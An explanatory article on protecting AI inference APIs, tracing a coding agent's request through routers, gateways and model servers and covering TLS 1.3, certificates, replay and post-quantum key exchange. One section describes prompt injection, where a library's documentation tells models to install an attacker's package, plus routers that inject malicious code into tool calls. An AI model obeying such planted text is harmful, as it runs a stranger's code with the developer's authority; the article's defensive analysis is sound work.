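# Protecting AI APIs and Inference Pipelines with TLS, Access Control and Monitoring

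## How a request travels through an AI service, and who could read or change it

An AI inference service runs a trained model on its own machines and answers requests that arrive over a network. Customers' programs reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program asks another for work. They send requests to an endpoint, the network address at which the service accepts them. Much of what they send is private, such as source code or a draft contract. Before that text reaches the processor that runs the model, it passes through several machines, which often belong to more than one company.

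Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address, is the standard protection for such traffic. It encrypts a connection, detects changes to the data and authenticates the server. The current version, 1.3, is meant to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). But a request to a model usually crosses several connections in a row, and a machine decrypts the text where one ends and the next begins. Access control (rules on who may call the service and what each caller may do) and monitoring (recording and checking what callers and staff did) cover what happens on those machines.

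### A coding agent and a missing package

Suppose a developer's build fails while they are using a coding agent, a program that sends code to a language model and carries out the steps in the model's replies. The agent sends the model the error message and `billing.js`, a private source file. The model returns a tool call, which is structured output specifying an action for the client's software to take. Here, the action is to run `npm install lodash`, which downloads and installs a public JavaScript package. The agent runs the command and sends the result to the model, and the process repeats.

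*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same exchange as an example. It calls the coding agent the sharpest case because the agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so a tool call carries the developer's own authority. A leak on the way out exposes a company file. A change on the way back can do more harm, because altering one package name is enough to run a stranger's code with the developer's permissions, and the company may lose control of the laptop.

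### From the laptop to the model and back

| Place on the path | Condition of the source file and the tool call |
|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Readable |
| Laptop to router | Encrypted with TLS |
| Router (optional) | Readable |
| Router to provider's gateway | Encrypted, in a separate TLS connection |
| Gateway and scheduler | Readable |
| Links between the provider's servers | Depends on the operator; some serving software sends plaintext by default |
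| Model servers | Readable |
| Caches and logs | Readable to software and staff with access, even where the disk is encrypted |

On the laptop, the agent packs the file, the error message and a description of its tools into JSON, a plain-text data format. It attaches a credential to prove the caller's identity, usually an API key, which is a secret string tied to the customer's account. TLS then encrypts the whole request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends all prompts and model outputs over TLS 1.2 or later, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. It also stores session transcripts in plaintext on the developer's disk for 30 days by default, so someone who steals the laptop could read them without breaking TLS.

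Many companies put a router next on the path. A router is a server, often run by a third party, that forwards requests to several model providers, so that the customer has one address, one key and one bill. It can't do this if the requests stay encrypted. Xie and colleagues explain that the router ends the client's TLS connection, opens a separate one to the provider, and in between holds the prompt, the tool descriptions, the credentials in the traffic and the model's answer in plaintext. Even if both connections work correctly, the client cannot tell whether the router passed on the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

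Requests enter the provider's system through a gateway, which here means any server that receives requests for one or more model services, checks them and passes them on. A router is one kind of gateway. In llm-d, software for serving language models across many machines, a proxy at this point decrypts incoming traffic, a step called TLS termination. Red Hat (2026) traced a request through an llm-d installation on Amazon's cloud, from the client to a load balancer, then to the gateway and a model server. In that installation, mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates, covers traffic between the programs inside the cluster, but the gateway listens for plain HTTP on port 80. An operator who copied the demonstration without adding TLS at the entrance would leave requests unencrypted as they arrive at the gateway.

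Before forwarding a request, the gateway queries a scheduler to choose a model server. The scheduler bases its choice on the length of each server's queue and on which server has already processed the same opening text. *Lodestar* (2026) notes that this is a different job from scheduling inside a single server. It also requires an index of what each server's cache holds. In Red Hat's installation, the scheduler's log records that it sent a response body back to the proxy, so a list of the places where plaintext appears would have to include the scheduler.

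Model servers perform inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output. NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* describes the sequence in Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving system. A frontend program puts the request into the template the model expects and splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In Red Hat's test, the two-word prompt "Say hello" became 31 tokens, most of them from the template. One worker then processes all the input tokens in parallel (prefill) and stores the intermediate results in a KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. A second worker copies that cache directly from one graphics processor to another and generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). The frontend turns the tokens back into text. By default, the frontend and the workers communicate over direct TCP connections,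 and TCP has no encryption of its own. The *Security* page for vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, describes all communication between vLLM's machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put them on an isolated network.

Model servers cannot currently work on encrypted text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference performs mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplication, on the values of the inputs and the model's weights, so it needs those values unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, is not mature enough for the scale and speed that inference demands. Some plaintext is therefore unavoidable, but less than most services have. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* identifies only two components of the company's service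 that must operate on readable user text: the API server, which turns a prompt into tokens, and the inference server, which runs the model. Other machines on the path could in principle carry ciphertext.

Copies of the data remain after the service sends its answer. *Simple is Better* (2026) describes how a request's KV cache stays in graphics or main memory after generation finishes, because the next request may begin with the same text. Logs last far longer. For commercial customers of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, on encrypted disks. Customers on its enterprise plan can arrange for zero retention, but Anthropic's *Zero data retention* terms still allow the company to keep a session for up to two years if it has flagged the session for a policy violation. Disk encryption protects the logs if someone steals the disk, but not from an employee or program that reads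 them through the running system, which decrypts the data.

The answer returns along the same path, usually as a stream: the service sends each piece of text as the model produces it instead of waiting for the end. Many APIs do this with server-sent events, a web standard for pushing a series of small messages over one open connection. *Mirage* (2026) breaks down the delay that a client can measure. For an answer of N tokens, the total is the time to the first token plus the N − 1 gaps between tokens:

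total time = TTFT + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N

Time to first token (TTFT) mostly reflects queueing and prefill, and each inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap before the next token. In a made-up but plausible example, a 41-token answer with a TTFT of 0.5 seconds and ITLs of 20 milliseconds takes 0.5 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.3 seconds. Encryption hides the words in the stream, but an observer can still see much of this timing and the sizes of the messages.

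### Five goals, and a failure of each

Security engineers split "secure" into separate goals because a system can meet one and miss another. In one definition from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *confidentiality* means that sensitive information does not reach unauthorized entities. Confidentiality fails in the example if a contractor who maintains the provider's logs opens `billing.js` out of curiosity. NIST's *data integrity* means that nobody has altered data without authorization in storage, during processing or in transit. Integrity fails if the model outputs `lodash` but a package with a nearly identical name reaches the laptop.

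NIST most often defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Encryption offers little protection without it. If the developer, tired of certificate warnings, turns off the certificate check in the agent's settings, the agent may open an encrypted connection to an impostor and send it `billing.js`.

Authorization, which people often confuse with authentication, determines what an authenticated caller may do. An intern's genuine key can still open the billing team's stored conversations if nobody has limited its access. Accountability requires that an entity's actions, in NIST's words, "may be traced uniquely to that entity". If twenty developers share one API key, the provider's records after a bad installation show that the company made the request, but not whose laptop it came from.

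### Who might attack

The least powerful attacker only observes traffic. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi or an internet provider can copy every packet between the laptop and the service, but TLS limits what they learn to sizes, times and addresses. An active attacker on the same network can also alter packets, drop them or answer in the server's place. If the client checks certificates, this attacker can break the connection but cannot substitute a different package name, because the client rejects altered data when it fails TLS's checks.

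A dishonest intermediary has a much easier task, because the customer has handed it the plaintext. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that a malicious router does not have to defeat transport security. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers and caught nine injecting malicious code.

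Another customer with a valid account and TLS connection may send requests to the same model server at the same time. Both customers' requests then share a scheduler, processors and often a cache. *Mirage* covers attacks that exploit the cache's effect on response times, and *BlockJack* (2026) covers faults that redirect the cache's address lookups across customers.

Insiders work for the provider, or for the cloud company whose machines the provider rents. Cohere, which sells language models, warns in its *Security Model* that without special hardware protection, a highly privileged party can read anything in a host's memory. Removing employees' logins does not fully solve this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an operator can also use a cloud service's control plane, a set of administrative interfaces, to duplicate a machine or change its security policy without logging in to it.

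A thief needs no technical skill to use a valid credential. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a single leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens.

| Attacker | TLS | Access control | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observer on the network | Hides content; sizes and timing stay visible | No bearing | Copying leaves no trace in the service's records |
| Active attacker who alters packets | Exposes altered data and impostor servers; cannot prevent blocking | Little bearing | Failed connections may show up |
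| Dishonest intermediary | Protects the links on either side, not the router itself | Can limit which routers staff use and which commands an agent runs | Records from both ends, if someone compares them, can reveal a change |
| Another customer on the same server | No bearing | Keeps customers' data and caches apart | May reveal repeated probing |
| Insider | Helps only against staff who can tap a link but not log in to a server | Limits who can reach servers, keys and logs | Records who opened what, if the insider cannot edit the record |
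| Thief with a valid credential | Protects the thief's traffic as well as the owner's | Limits the damage through expiry dates, spending caps and narrow permissions | Often the only way to notice |

TLS is decisive in the top two rows and weak or irrelevant in the rest. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organization RAND, likewise treats encryption in transit as one control among several. It also asks operators to issue a unique API token to each application, restrict that token to the minimum necessary privileges and monitor for misuse.

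### Hostile text that arrives by a legitimate route

Prompt injection is another danger, but it is not in the table because it does not depend on a position along the path. Suppose the developer's project includes a downloaded library whose documentation contains a sentence directing language models to install a certain package before fixing any build. The agent sends the documentation along with `billing.js`, and the model treats that sentence as an instruction and returns a tool call for the attacker's package. The effect on the laptop is the same as that of a tampered message.

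TLS delivered the hostile sentence intact, the service authenticated the customer, and the laptop received exactly the tool call the model wrote. Fu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which influences what the model produces, from a malicious router, which changes a benign answer after the model has produced it. A signature from the provider could expose the router's change because the altered message would differ from the original, and Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes such signatures for model APIs. Signatures would not reveal prompt injection, because the provider would unknowingly sign the malicious tool call. Guan also states that the scheme does not prove that an output is true.

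Even well-configured encryption does not prevent prompt injection. Access control can limit the harm, for example by allowing the agent to install only company-approved packages or by requiring it to ask the developer first. These rules limit what the agent may do with an answer but do not control how the answer reaches it.

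## What a TLS connection guarantees

TLS protects each encrypted hop between the laptop and the model. Its current specification is RFC 9846, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published in July 2026. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, its protections should hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network. They apply only between the two ends of a single connection, so they stop at the router if the developer uses one.

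RFC 9846 replaces RFC 8446, the original definition of TLS 1.3. Rescorla calls it a minor update, and software that follows one document can still connect to software that follows the other. But a few changes impose new requirements on operators. Endpoints may no longer negotiate TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and they must create a fresh key share for every connection. Claude Code's minimum of TLS 1.2 complies because that version is still allowed.

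### The handshake

A connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. The handshake normally takes one round trip before the client can send its request.

| Message | Sender | Main contents | On the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | Client | Random value, supported algorithms, key share | Readable |
| ServerHello | Server | Random value, chosen algorithms, key share | Readable |
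| EncryptedExtensions | Server | Remaining connection settings | Encrypted |
| Certificate | Server | Server's name and public key, with a certificate authority's signature | Encrypted |
| CertificateVerify | Server | Signature over the handshake so far | Encrypted |
| Finished | Server, then client | Keyed checksum over the handshake so far | Encrypted |

The server may also ask for a client certificate, though a coding agent usually identifies itself with an API key instead.

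A key share is the public half of a temporary key pair. In the classic Diffie-Hellman method, both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The client picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing by p). The server picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the same result:

(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab) mod p

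If p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the client sends 4, the server sends 10, and both compute 18. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10, and with numbers this small could find the secrets by trying every exponent. The smallest prime in TLS 1.3's standard groups has 2,048 bits. At that size, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the secrets, though a large quantum computer could. Most connections apply the same idea to points on an elliptic curve, where a key share can be as short as 32 bytes.

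This key exchange protects against the café owner who only listens, but not against an active attacker who carries out one exchange with the laptop and another with the provider, because neither side yet knows whose key share it received.

Both sides next feed the shared secret into a key-derivation function, which turns one secret into many independent keys. In simplified form:

traffic secret = KDF(shared secret, label, hash of the messages so far)

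The label gives each purpose its own key, so an attacker cannot take a record that the laptop sent and pass it off as one from the server. The hash makes the keys depend on the exact messages exchanged. If an attacker deletes the strongest algorithms from the ClientHello to make the server choose a weaker one, the laptop and the server hash different messages, derive different keys and cannot decrypt what the other sends next. Because the hash also covers both random values, every handshake produces new keys.

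The Certificate message gives the laptop the public key that belongs to the server's name. Anyone can connect to the provider, copy its certificate and present it elsewhere, so the server must also prove that it holds the matching private key. It does this in the CertificateVerify message by signing a hash of the handshake with that key. A man in the middle, who sits between the two sides and impersonates each to the other, can't make this signature without the private key. Forwarding the provider's own signature also fails, because the provider signed a handshake with different key shares.

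The Finished message contains a checksum over the handshake so far, including the certificate and signature, that only someone with the new keys can compute. It confirms that both sides hold the same keys and links those keys to the identity in the certificate. TLS 1.3 also helps clients detect attackers who try to force the connection back to an older version. When a TLS 1.3 server negotiates TLS 1.2, it must end its random value with eight fixed bytes, the ASCII letters "DOWNGRD" followed by a byte with the value 1. A client that supports TLS 1.3 aborts the connection if it receives them.

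Unless it uses an optional mode called early data, the client may not send application data before its own Finished message, so the API key and `billing.js` stay on the laptop until the server has proved its identity.

### Forward secrecy

The temporary key shares also provide *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals the server's long-term private key after a connection still cannot decrypt that connection. Suppose an attacker records the upload of `billing.js` in March and steals the provider's private key in June. The provider used that key only for signing, so the March recording stays unreadable. However, the attacker can impersonate the provider from June until the certificate expires or clients stop accepting it. TLS 1.3 removed static RSA, a TLS 1.2 option in which the client encrypted the starting secret with the server's long-term public key. With static RSA, the theft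 in June would have exposed the file from March.

Forward secrecy depends on deleting temporary secrets. A server that keeps them, or uses one key share for a month, has in effect created another long-term key that can be stolen, which is why the new ban on reuse matters. Forward secrecy also doesn't protect later traffic on the same connection. TLS derives each new traffic secret from the last, so an attacker who copies one from the laptop's memory can compute every later key on that connection. Only a new handshake stops this, so if an agent keeps one connection open all day, a stolen secret exposes the rest of the day's traffic.

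### What happens to an altered tool call

After the handshake, TLS splits the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and protects each one with authenticated encryption. The algorithm encrypts the record and computes a tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every byte of the record. By default, TLS 1.3 software must support AES-128-GCM, which has a 16-byte tag.

Without the tag, an attacker could edit the tool call while it was still encrypted. AES-GCM encrypts each byte by XORing it with a secret byte, so flipping a bit in the encrypted byte flips the same bit in the decrypted one. The codes for `a` and `o` are 61 and 6F in hexadecimal, which XOR to 0E. An attacker who guessed which encrypted byte held the `a` in `lodash` could XOR that byte with 0E, without knowing the key, and the command would decrypt to `npm install lodosh`. The attacker could already have published a package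 under that name.

Because of that single changed byte, the tag does not match, so the laptop's TLS software sends a `bad_record_mac` alert and closes the connection. It passes none of the record to the agent, so no install command runs and the developer sees a network error. The attacker could try to guess the right tag, but there are 2^128 possible values, and after each failure the next connection uses new keys.

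Each side also counts the records it sends and receives. The count never travels over the network. TLS combines it with a secret value from the handshake to form the nonce, an input to the encryption that must differ for every record:

nonce = secret starting value XOR sequence number

If the starting value ends in 5A, record 7 uses a nonce ending in 5D and record 8 uses one ending in 52. If the model's answer spans several records and an attacker swaps these two, the laptop tries to decrypt record 8 with the nonce for record 7, the tag check fails and the connection closes. The same thing happens if the attacker sends record 7 twice, or removes it and lets record 8 through. Packets that arrive out of order in normal network traffic don't cause these failures, because TCP puts the data back in order before TLS processes it.

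Counting records cannot reveal that some are missing from the end. If the attacker forges a TCP close after record 7, the laptop holds a run of valid records with no sign that more should follow. TLS therefore requires each side to send an encrypted `close_notify` alert, which the attacker cannot forge, before it stops sending. If the connection closes without one, the client cannot determine whether it has the whole answer. A truncated tool call will usually fail to parse as JSON, but truncated advice can look complete. For example, "This upgrade is safe" might have continued "unless you use Node 16". The agent should treat a missing alert as an error. Since many clients reuse one connection for several requests, the agent should also wait for the API's own end-of-answer message before acting.

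Rescorla puts the safe limit for a single AES-GCM key at about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes. A coding agent won't get near that on one connection, but a busy link between servers might. RFC 9846 now requires the sender to change keys or close the connection before reaching the limit.

### What a certificate proves

These protections apply to a connection with whoever holds the private key, so the client must still check that the key belongs to the intended service. The TLS specification leaves most details of this check to other documents. In practice, the client checks that the certificate has not expired and lists the name the client tried to reach. It also checks that a chain of signatures leads from the certificate to a certificate authority (CA) in its root store, the list of authorities it trusts. Before signing, the CA should have checked that the applicant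 controls the name, for example by asking them to publish a particular value at that address.

A valid certificate therefore proves that a server's operator controls the domain name, but not that the operator is trustworthy. A router that rewrites tool calls, like the nine that Liu and colleagues found injecting code, can get a certificate for its own domain as easily as any other router. So can someone who registers a domain one letter away from the provider's. In both cases TLS works as designed, but the client sends `billing.js` to the wrong party.

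A certificate can also become unreliable before it expires, because the domain changes hands or someone steals the private key. A CA can revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid early, but clients often don't get that information in time. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives this as one reason for making certificates expire sooner. The Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates, passed the measure with no votes against and five abstentions.

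The maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the schedule in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025). Stanford University notes that certificates issued before the change keep their full term, so some 398-day ones will last until April 2027. The new rules also cut how long a CA may reuse a check of domain control, from 398 days to 10.

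Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, is moving faster. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* lists a default certificate lifetime of 90 days, an optional lifetime of six days and a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. Let's Encrypt will also cut how long it relies on a domain check from 30 days to 7 hours.

A thief who copies a server's key on the day its certificate is issued could use it for more than a year under the old limit, but for less than seven weeks under the 2029 limit. Operators will have to renew certificates about eight times a year, which few will want to do by hand. If a renewal fails and the certificate expires, every client that checks dates will refuse to connect, and a developer with a deadline may be tempted to turn the checks off.

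### A client that does not check

If the client doesn't check certificates, whoever runs the café's Wi-Fi can impersonate the provider with a certificate they made themselves, and the rest of the handshake still succeeds. The signature in CertificateVerify is valid because it matches the key in that certificate. Finished and the tags on later records are valid too. The attacker opens a second, normal connection to the provider, relays the traffic, and reads the API key and `billing.js`. They can also replace `lodash` in the answer with any other package and encrypt the answer again with a correct tag. Rescorla writes that such a connection has "no protection against an active man-in-the-middle attack".

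Certificate errors often have an innocent cause, such as a company running its own CA for internal servers or a security appliance that decrypts outgoing traffic for inspection. Adding the company's or appliance's CA to the client's root store fixes the error, and the client still checks certificates but trusts one more authority. In the JavaScript runtime Node.js, `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` adds a CA, while `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` turns the check off for the whole program. Security staff can search code and configuration files for the second setting and remove it.

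Another option, called pinning, is to give the client the server's public key in advance and have it accept no other. This also protects against mistakes by CAs, but the client stops working if the provider changes keys without notice.

### A certificate issued to the wrong party

A client that makes every check can still accept a certificate that a trusted CA should not have issued. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina CA issued 12 certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS resolver (a service that looks up the network address behind a name) at that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that the certificates were issued for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong IP address.

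An attacker would have needed the private key for one of these certificates, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but admits that it would probably not see an attacker on the path between a user and its servers.

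The coding agent would have been fairly well protected against this mistake. A false resolver could have sent the laptop to the wrong address for the model API, but the server there would still have needed a certificate for the API's name. A wrongly issued certificate for that name would be as bad as having no check. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates.

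The DigiNotar break-in prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates CAs issue. The logs let the owner of a name find a CA's mistake, though they do not prevent it. Fina had logged its certificates, and Zhang (2025) brought them to public attention in *Incident Report* on 3 September 2025, when three were still valid. Cloudflare, which runs such a log, had missed them for 18 months because its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its staff had also misjudged two reports in the preceding days.

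Shorter lifetimes would have helped only partly. One of the certificates was valid for one year from 24 May 2025, and Fina did not revoke it until 4 September. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired on 10 July, more than seven weeks before the first public report. But Fina issued four more after it, so a thief with access to Fina's systems could have switched to a newer one.

The operator of an AI service can watch the logs for its own names and ask the CA to revoke any certificate it did not request. Customers need a separate defence, because a hacked CA could leave its false certificates out of the logs. Many browsers reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs contain it, but an agent built on an ordinary HTTP library usually doesn't check for this. A company that manages its own laptops can limit the agent's root store to the CAs its providers use, so that a mistake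 at any other CA cannot affect the agent.

### A request that runs twice

TLS 1.3 has an optional fast mode with weaker protection. The server can give the client a session ticket, which identifies a secret they share. On the next connection, the client can use this secret to encrypt a request and send it with the ClientHello, without waiting for a reply. The specification calls this early data, or 0-RTT (zero round-trip time) data.

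The key that encrypts early data depends only on a secret from an earlier connection and the client's own message. In an ordinary connection, the server also contributes a fresh random value and key share, so an attacker can't replay a recording. An attacker who copies early data can send it to another of the provider's servers, which may accept it and run the request again, though the attacker can't read or change the request. Early data may also lack forward secrecy, depending on how the server stores its tickets.

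If the request is a model call, the customer may pay for it more than once. The specification requires at least that each server instance accept the same early data no more than once. If a provider with 50 servers does only this and charges $0.40 for a long request, replaying one recording could run the request 50 times and cost the customer $20.

Duplicate actions can do more damage than duplicate charges, depending on where the action runs. A replay would not make the laptop install `lodash` again, because the second response goes to the attacker, who cannot decrypt it. But some services run tools on their own machines, so replaying a request that tells a hosted agent to send an email or place an order may repeat that action.

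The easiest remedy is to avoid sending model calls as early data. Early data saves one round trip, perhaps 50 milliseconds, on an answer that often takes more than a second. TLS software must leave it off unless an application requests it, so the operator mainly has to check that nobody has enabled it on a gateway.

A service that wants early data can accept each ticket only once, or record recent ClientHellos and refuse repeats. Its servers have to share those records, because if each region keeps its own, an attacker can run the request once per region. Checking that a ClientHello is recent is not enough by itself. Rescorla suggests a tolerance of around ten seconds for clients on the internet, and warns that an attacker might fit billions of replays into the permitted window.

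Even without early data, a request can run twice. An attacker who cuts the connection after the request arrives, but before the answer gets back, may cause the agent to send the request again. TLS handles the retry as a new message on a new connection, and Rescorla leaves the problem to the application. Commonly, the agent puts a unique ID on each request and reuses that ID when it retries. The server records which IDs it has handled and, if one repeats, returns the stored result instead of sending the email again.

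## How long recorded traffic stays secret

Someone who cannot decrypt a connection today can still record it and try to decrypt it later. The café owner's copy of the `billing.js` upload contains both key shares, which were sent unencrypted, and every encrypted record that followed. If someone finds a way to compute one side's temporary secret from its key share, the owner can compute the shared secret, derive the same keys as the laptop, and read the file, the API key and the model's answer. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't require a stolen long-term key.

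Security engineers call the tactic *harvest now, decrypt later*. They have mostly feared Shor's algorithm, which would let a large enough quantum computer recover the secrets behind both classical Diffie-Hellman and its elliptic-curve form. Nobody has built such a machine, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) stated on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The threat is to the key exchange rather than to the AES encryption of the records. In *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*, Ristic (2026) expects quantum computers to leave symmetric encryption such as AES largely unaffected.

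Forged signatures are a less urgent problem. The laptop needs the provider's signature only during the handshake, so an attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2035 cannot get into a connection that closed in 2026. Operators can therefore replace their certificates any time before the attack exists. Long-lived hardware is an exception, because a server bought today may check firmware updates (changes to its built-in startup software) against a key the manufacturer fixed in its hardware, and may still trust that key in 2035. The NSA called this threat "trust now, exploit later" in an announcement of 1 October.

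### Mosca's inequality

How soon an organization needs a new key exchange depends on what it sends. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the question to three numbers: x, the years the data must stay secret; y, the years it will take to migrate; and z, the years until someone can break the current key exchange. There is a problem if

x + y > z

If the migration takes y years and each request must stay secret for x years, the last request sent before the migration ends must stay secret until year x + y. If an attack that breaks the encryption arrives before then, anyone who recorded that request can read it while it still needs to be secret.

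Suppose a hospital sends a model prompts that describe patients' psychiatric histories. The prompts should stay secret for 40 years, the migration will take two, and the attack is ten years away. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 42 years, far more than ten. Even an instant migration would not fully solve the hospital's problem, because the secrecy period alone is longer than ten years. Migrating protects only later prompts, and those that someone recorded last week will still be sensitive when the attack arrives.

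For `billing.js`, three years of secrecy (x = 3) may be enough, since the code will have changed by then. With the same y and z, x + y = 3 + 2 = 5, which doesn't exceed z, so the file is safe. If the attack is only four years away (z = 4), the file is no longer safe. A request sent t years from now is at risk when t + x > z, which here means any request sent after the first year. The company could avoid this exposure by migrating in one year instead of two.

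The values of z in these examples are guesses. The attack could also come from a mathematical advance that works on ordinary computers, and nobody can predict when that might happen. An organization has more control over x and y. Removing patients' names before a prompt leaves the hospital lowers x, and so does regularly changing any password stored in a source file.

### Two key exchanges in one handshake

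Post-quantum cryptography uses algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. The main one for key exchange is ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024. Its security relies on the difficulty of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small deliberate errors.

In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 101 and the client's secret is 7. The client publishes the pairs (23, 61) and (40, 79). In each pair, the second number is 7 times the first plus an error of 1. To send the bit 1, the server adds the pairs and then adds 50, about half of 101, to the second number, which gives (63, 89). The client computes 89 − 7 × 63, which is 52 modulo 101. That is close to 50, so the bit was 1. For the bit 0, the client would have got 2.

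An eavesdropper could break the toy version by trying all 101 possible secrets. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, has 768 secret numbers, and the errors prevent the usual methods for solving simultaneous equations from working. The server also combines the public numbers at random and adds its own errors.

ML-KEM is fairly new, so engineers combine it with an older method in a *hybrid key exchange*. The usual one, X25519MLKEM768, pairs ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman:

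1. The laptop creates a temporary key pair for each method. It puts both public keys, 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519, into the key share in its ClientHello.
2. The server creates its own X25519 key pair and computes the elliptic-curve secret. It then uses the laptop's ML-KEM public key to produce a second secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext that contains it.
3. The ServerHello carries that ciphertext and the server's X25519 public key back to the laptop.
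4. The laptop computes the same elliptic-curve secret and recovers the other one from the ciphertext with its ML-KEM private key.
5. Both sides join the two 32-byte secrets end to end and feed the result into the key derivation in place of the single shared secret.

An attacker who breaks only X25519 learns 32 of the 64 bytes that go into the key-derivation function. The other 32 still have 2^256 possible values, and the function's output looks as random to someone who knows half the input as to someone who knows none of it. The same is true for an attacker who breaks only ML-KEM.

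Ristic recounts that Google and Cloudflare tested hybrids in 2019 with two other post-quantum algorithms, and that researchers broke one of them, SIKE, three years later. The hybrid design still protected the test connections that used SIKE, because anyone who had recorded them would also have had to break the elliptic-curve half.

But an attacker who has recorded traffic protected by the hybrid can break one half in 2030 and wait for a way to break the other. A large quantum computer would break X25519, so only ML-KEM protects the recording against someone who has one. X25519 protects it if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, as happened with SIKE.

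The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone for the systems it oversees, and Ristic describes a long dispute about this in the Internet Engineering Task Force. One side wants a published specification for ML-KEM alone, arguing that vendors will build it for the NSA anyway and should all follow the same one. Opponents object to endorsing what they consider a less safe option when the hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 already works. For an AI service, the hybrid looks like the better choice, because dropping X25519 would save only 32 bytes in each direction. ML-KEM accounts for most of the added data, about 1,100 bytes each way. Google measured a median increase of 4% in handshake time in 2024.

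### Browsers have moved faster than servers

Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites. When it can't answer a visitor's request itself, it opens a second connection to the website's own machine, the origin server. In August 2026, according to Ristic, about 71% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used hybrid key exchange, but only about 11% of origin servers supported it. On 4 December, GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported that the first figure had risen to 73% of human connections.

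These percentages measure different things, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) also points out. One chart on Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* gives a share of requests. The other gives a share of scanned servers, and each server counts once however many requests it handles. If the 11 upgraded servers in every 100 were the busiest, they could carry most of the traffic. The gap therefore shows that most server operators have not upgraded, but it does not show how much traffic remains exposed.

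API clients' support for the hybrid key exchange is probably closer to that of servers than that of browsers. Browsers update themselves, and Chrome has supported the hybrid since version 131. A coding agent or a router uses whatever TLS library its developers installed, perhaps years ago. OpenSSL, one of the most common, added ML-KEM only in version 3.5, in April 2025. The hybrid also requires TLS 1.3, so a client that still accepts TLS 1.2, as Claude Code does, loses this protection when it connects to a server that supports nothing newer.

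If the developer uses a router, a hybrid key exchange between the laptop and the router does not protect the connection from the router to the provider, and an attacker who wants `billing.js` needs to record only the weaker of the two connections. Attackers also have reason to record links between servers, because one link may carry the prompts of thousands of customers.

Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the company probes origin servers to learn which key exchanges they support, then prefers a post-quantum one where it can. Servers that lack post-quantum support still need an upgrade. Customers can check a provider's public endpoint for such support with a Cloudflare Radar tool that tests any public host. The tool cannot test the private links behind that endpoint, so customers have to ask the provider about those.

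### What AI models have found

AI models now help search for attacks, which makes a comfortable value of z harder to defend. In July 2026 they produced results on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on reduced-round AES, a version of the cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling. Cryptographers study reduced versions to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Neither result exposes recorded TLS traffic, because TLS doesn't use HAWK and runs AES with every round.

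The next findings came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie ML-KEM. Solving equations with small errors amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. Three of the papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth proves that a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM's type of lattice in a new way.

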